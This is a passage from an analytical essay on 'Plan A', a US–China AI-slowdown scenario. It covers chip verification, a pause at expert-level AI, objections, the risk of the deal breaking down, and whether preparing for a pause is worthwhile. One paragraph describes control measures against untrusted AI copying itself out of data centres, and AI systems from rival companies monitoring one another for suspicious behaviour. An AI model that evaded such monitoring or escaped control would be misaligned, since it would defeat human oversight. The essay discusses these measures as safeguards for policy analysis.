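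The two governments make their deal in 2029. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, look for the existing ones, and move them all to data centres that both sides can inspect. Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the group expects the governments to find 98.5% of existing chips. The inspection technology would take one or two years to get ready. Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* that the countries begin with a crude stopgap and gradually build a more mature system.

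In the early 2030s, companies develop better models under a limit on capability that both countries raise together. They must publish how they train their models, but they keep the finished models secret. Outsiders can check whether a company is doing something dangerous, and companies in other countries can catch up, which makes it harder for one company or government to dominate.

In the mid-2030s, the countries pause when AI is about as capable as the best human experts. They set huge numbers of these systems to work on alignment, without assuming the systems are trustworthy. The data centres' outside connections are so slow that a model would need decades to copy itself out, and AI systems from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade to solve alignment, but he finds it plausible that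 a billion aligned AI researchers working at 100 times human speed could do it in a few years.

Around 2040, if the two governments are confident that the systems are aligned, they give AI the final say over a few critical matters, such as whether anyone can launch nuclear weapons. People continue to decide ordinary policy. Development then proceeds to superintelligence. If alignment is still unsolved, the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely.

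Life would still change extremely quickly during this slowdown. Governments would have to cap economic growth at one doubling a year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans would have jobs. Everyone else would live on a dividend paid for by the growth. Alexander argues that the plan should appeal to people who want AI's benefits soon, since it could deliver a cure for cancer by 2035.

### Objections to Plan A

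Kokotajlo and his coauthors doubt that governments will adopt the plan, and put the chance that something like it happens at 5% to 20%. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Semafor compared the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. Kokotajlo answers in Axios' *First look* that it is still good to recommend what would work, even to people who probably won't listen.

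The deal might also collapse after both countries sign it. The group estimates a 50% chance that it breaks down or degrades significantly within ten years. If that chance is the same every year, a deal has a 71% chance of lasting 5 years and an 18% chance of lasting 25. This risk of collapse is the group's main reason to prefer a decade of careful progress to a complete shutdown. Alexander points to New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026.

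The 95% estimate for a well-run decade applies only if events follow the scenario. If the deal has a 50% chance of holding, and a breakdown leaves the same 20% chance as no slowdown, the overall chance is about 58%.

A breakdown could also leave the world worse off than before. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that computing power in the scenario grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If ten times as much computing power makes takeoff five times as fast, a takeoff that would have lasted a year could last two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a lower estimate, about three times as fast, which would still shorten the takeoff to around 40 days in 2033 and under five days in 2040.

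The AI Futures Project's remedy is to make the new data centres easy to destroy. America would build its new ones in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal failed, neither country could defend its machines there, so each would destroy its own to keep the other from seizing them, leaving both with roughly the computing power they had at the start. This could work in theory, but each government would have to put a growing part of its economy within reach of its main rival.

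*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI 2040 plan, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before anyone destroys anything. When a Chinese company makes a risky discovery in the scenario, the two presidents bargain, threaten each other and yell until they agree. Radar can detect a nuclear launch, but experts could argue for months about whether a new training method is dangerous. One country might also wreck the data centres for an unrelated reason, such as believing that its rival depends on them more.

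Kokotajlo replied that his team would welcome a better procedure, and that transparency would improve on the present even if governments had to handle disputes case by case. That is a fair defence of transparency, but it gives a cautious government little reason to accept the threat of mutual destruction.

The same essay warns that governments could read most of what people ask AI when nearly all work depends on it. Kokotajlo thinks a race would create even more dangerous opportunities for surveillance, and says the plan would still work if far more AI use were private.

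Other critics doubt that officials could slow research. In an online discussion with the AI Futures Project, one commenter imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a method that makes its model slightly smarter. In this scenario, American regulators are busy with complaints about bias and a data centre that harms fish, and companies elsewhere copy the method before the regulators act. The commenter expected such regulation to slow progress by a factor of two at most.

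This commenter would rather destroy the most advanced chip factories and the machines needed to build them. If the deal then failed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild, which would give them time to revive the deal. Kokotajlo thought this was plausibly as good as Plan A or better. But he worries that a secret project with 100,000 chips, which would be a small threat in a world full of computing power, would be a large one in a world without it.

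Estimates of the risk from secret projects under Plan A itself also differ. One author gives about a 20% chance that a secret project overtakes the deal or comes close enough to force a response. Another gives about a 10% chance that one reaches expert-level AI undetected before 2040. Both figures are well below the 50% risk that the deal itself fails, so keeping the governments committed may matter more than finding the last hidden chips.

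### A window of several decades

If lock-in is several decades away, governments have time for most of the slow work that a short window rules out. The Montreal Protocol took effect 14.5 years after the first scientific warning, so two efforts of that length could fit into 30 years. Inspectors could learn from their mistakes with weaker systems, and lawmakers could see which harms occurred before deciding what to ban.

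This is broadly the approach of those who see AI as a normal technology that society will take decades to absorb. They would rather build strong institutions, gather evidence and adapt than stop development now. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz reports a similar position from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Buterin favours speeding up defensive technologies, which would be useful whether or not superintelligence came soon. He sees the disagreement as mainly about how capable AI will become.

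Mowshowitz expects superintelligence soon, but agrees that if it were not coming before 2050, a plan as disruptive as Plan A would be a very large mistake. People would lose useful inventions and accept new controls to avoid a danger that was still far away. Alexander concedes that his argument for the plan is wrong if AI is only going to produce a few impressive innovations in the 2040s. One reader of Astral Codex Ten adds that slower progress would delay help with other problems, such as falling productivity.

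Some people would use decades of delay differently. A commenter in the AI Futures Project discussion proposed raising human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide whether to build superintelligence at all. Kokotajlo answered that a large increase across the whole population would take at least 40 years even if everything moved quickly, and that smarter people might just race faster. The commenter who would destroy the chip factories hopes instead for gradual political progress. France and Germany were bitter rivals a century ago and are now friends, and a similar change could make a later attempt at AI safer.

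These hopes justify a long pause only if the default window is short. If the window is already 40 years, people can try to improve politics and medicine without pausing AI. They should still begin the safety research early and check from time to time whether their findings work on newer models.

### Choosing without knowing the window

No government knows whether it has 3 years or 30, but it can compare the two possible mistakes. Suppose it orders a one-year pause now, and research continues at the ordinary rate. A person alive today gains almost 3 percentage points if the default wait is 3 years, and loses a little over 1 if it is 30. The pause is therefore worthwhile for that person if the chance of the short window is above about 29%. For humanity, which loses hardly anything by waiting, the threshold is about 1.5%.

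These thresholds leave out the ordinary benefits of AI and any harm from enforcing the pause, so the real thresholds are higher. They also assume the pause works.

Preparing for a pause costs much less than starting one. According to Kokotajlo's interview, the first inspection hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Governments would also have to train inspectors, keep records of chips and negotiate the text of an agreement. If they never needed these preparations, they would have wasted the money and created powers that a later government might abuse.

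Without preparation, they could lose much more. If inspection technology took one or two years to get ready, that would use up one to two thirds of a three-year window. A government that started preparing only when a crisis struck might have to choose between a pause it couldn't verify and no pause.

Suppose preparing for a pause did as much harm as lowering humanity's chance of survival by half a percentage point, a deliberately high estimate. In the three-year case, an ordinary one-year pause raises that chance by about 5 points. If preparation guaranteed such a pause, it would be worthwhile when the chance of a short window was above 10%. If governments had only a one-in-four chance of using what they had prepared, the threshold would rise to about 41%. If research were also five times as productive during the pause, the threshold would fall to about 12%. So preparation is worthwhile for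 anyone who takes a short window seriously, as long as governments would be fairly likely to act on it.

One compromise is to prepare now and agree to pause if AI reaches some milestone. Mowshowitz likes this idea in principle but doubts that anyone would keep the promise, because AI developers have passed many supposed red lines with almost no hesitation.

Alexander hopes that a crisis will make governments more willing to act and, like the economist Milton Friedman, thinks they will then choose from whatever plans are available. Mowshowitz cites the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments quickly adopted lockdowns and huge cash payments that had seemed impossible months earlier. People can therefore prepare plans that have no political support today. In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) notes that nobody has publicly worked through a rival proposal in nearly as much detail, and invites others to do so.

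Several beliefs would reverse the case for a pause, even in a short window. In the model, someone who cares only about people alive today should not delay if the launch risk is already below 11%, or if research hardly reduces it. For someone who also counts future generations, the risk threshold is 0.5%.

The choice also depends on how likely a great future is without a slowdown. The co-author estimates a 95% chance of a great future after a well-run slowdown and a 20% chance without one. On those estimates, even if every breakdown were fatal, the slowdown would be the better choice unless its chance of breaking down was above 79%. For a decade of crude limits, the threshold would be 60%. But someone who put the chance of a great future without any slowdown at 80% should reject even the well-run version if its chance of a fatal breakdown was above 16%.

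People who expect a window of several decades should also decide what would change their minds. The clearest sign of a shorter window would be an AI company that no longer needed human researchers, because takeoff might then last only months. A government that waited for that sign to start preparing would probably be too late.
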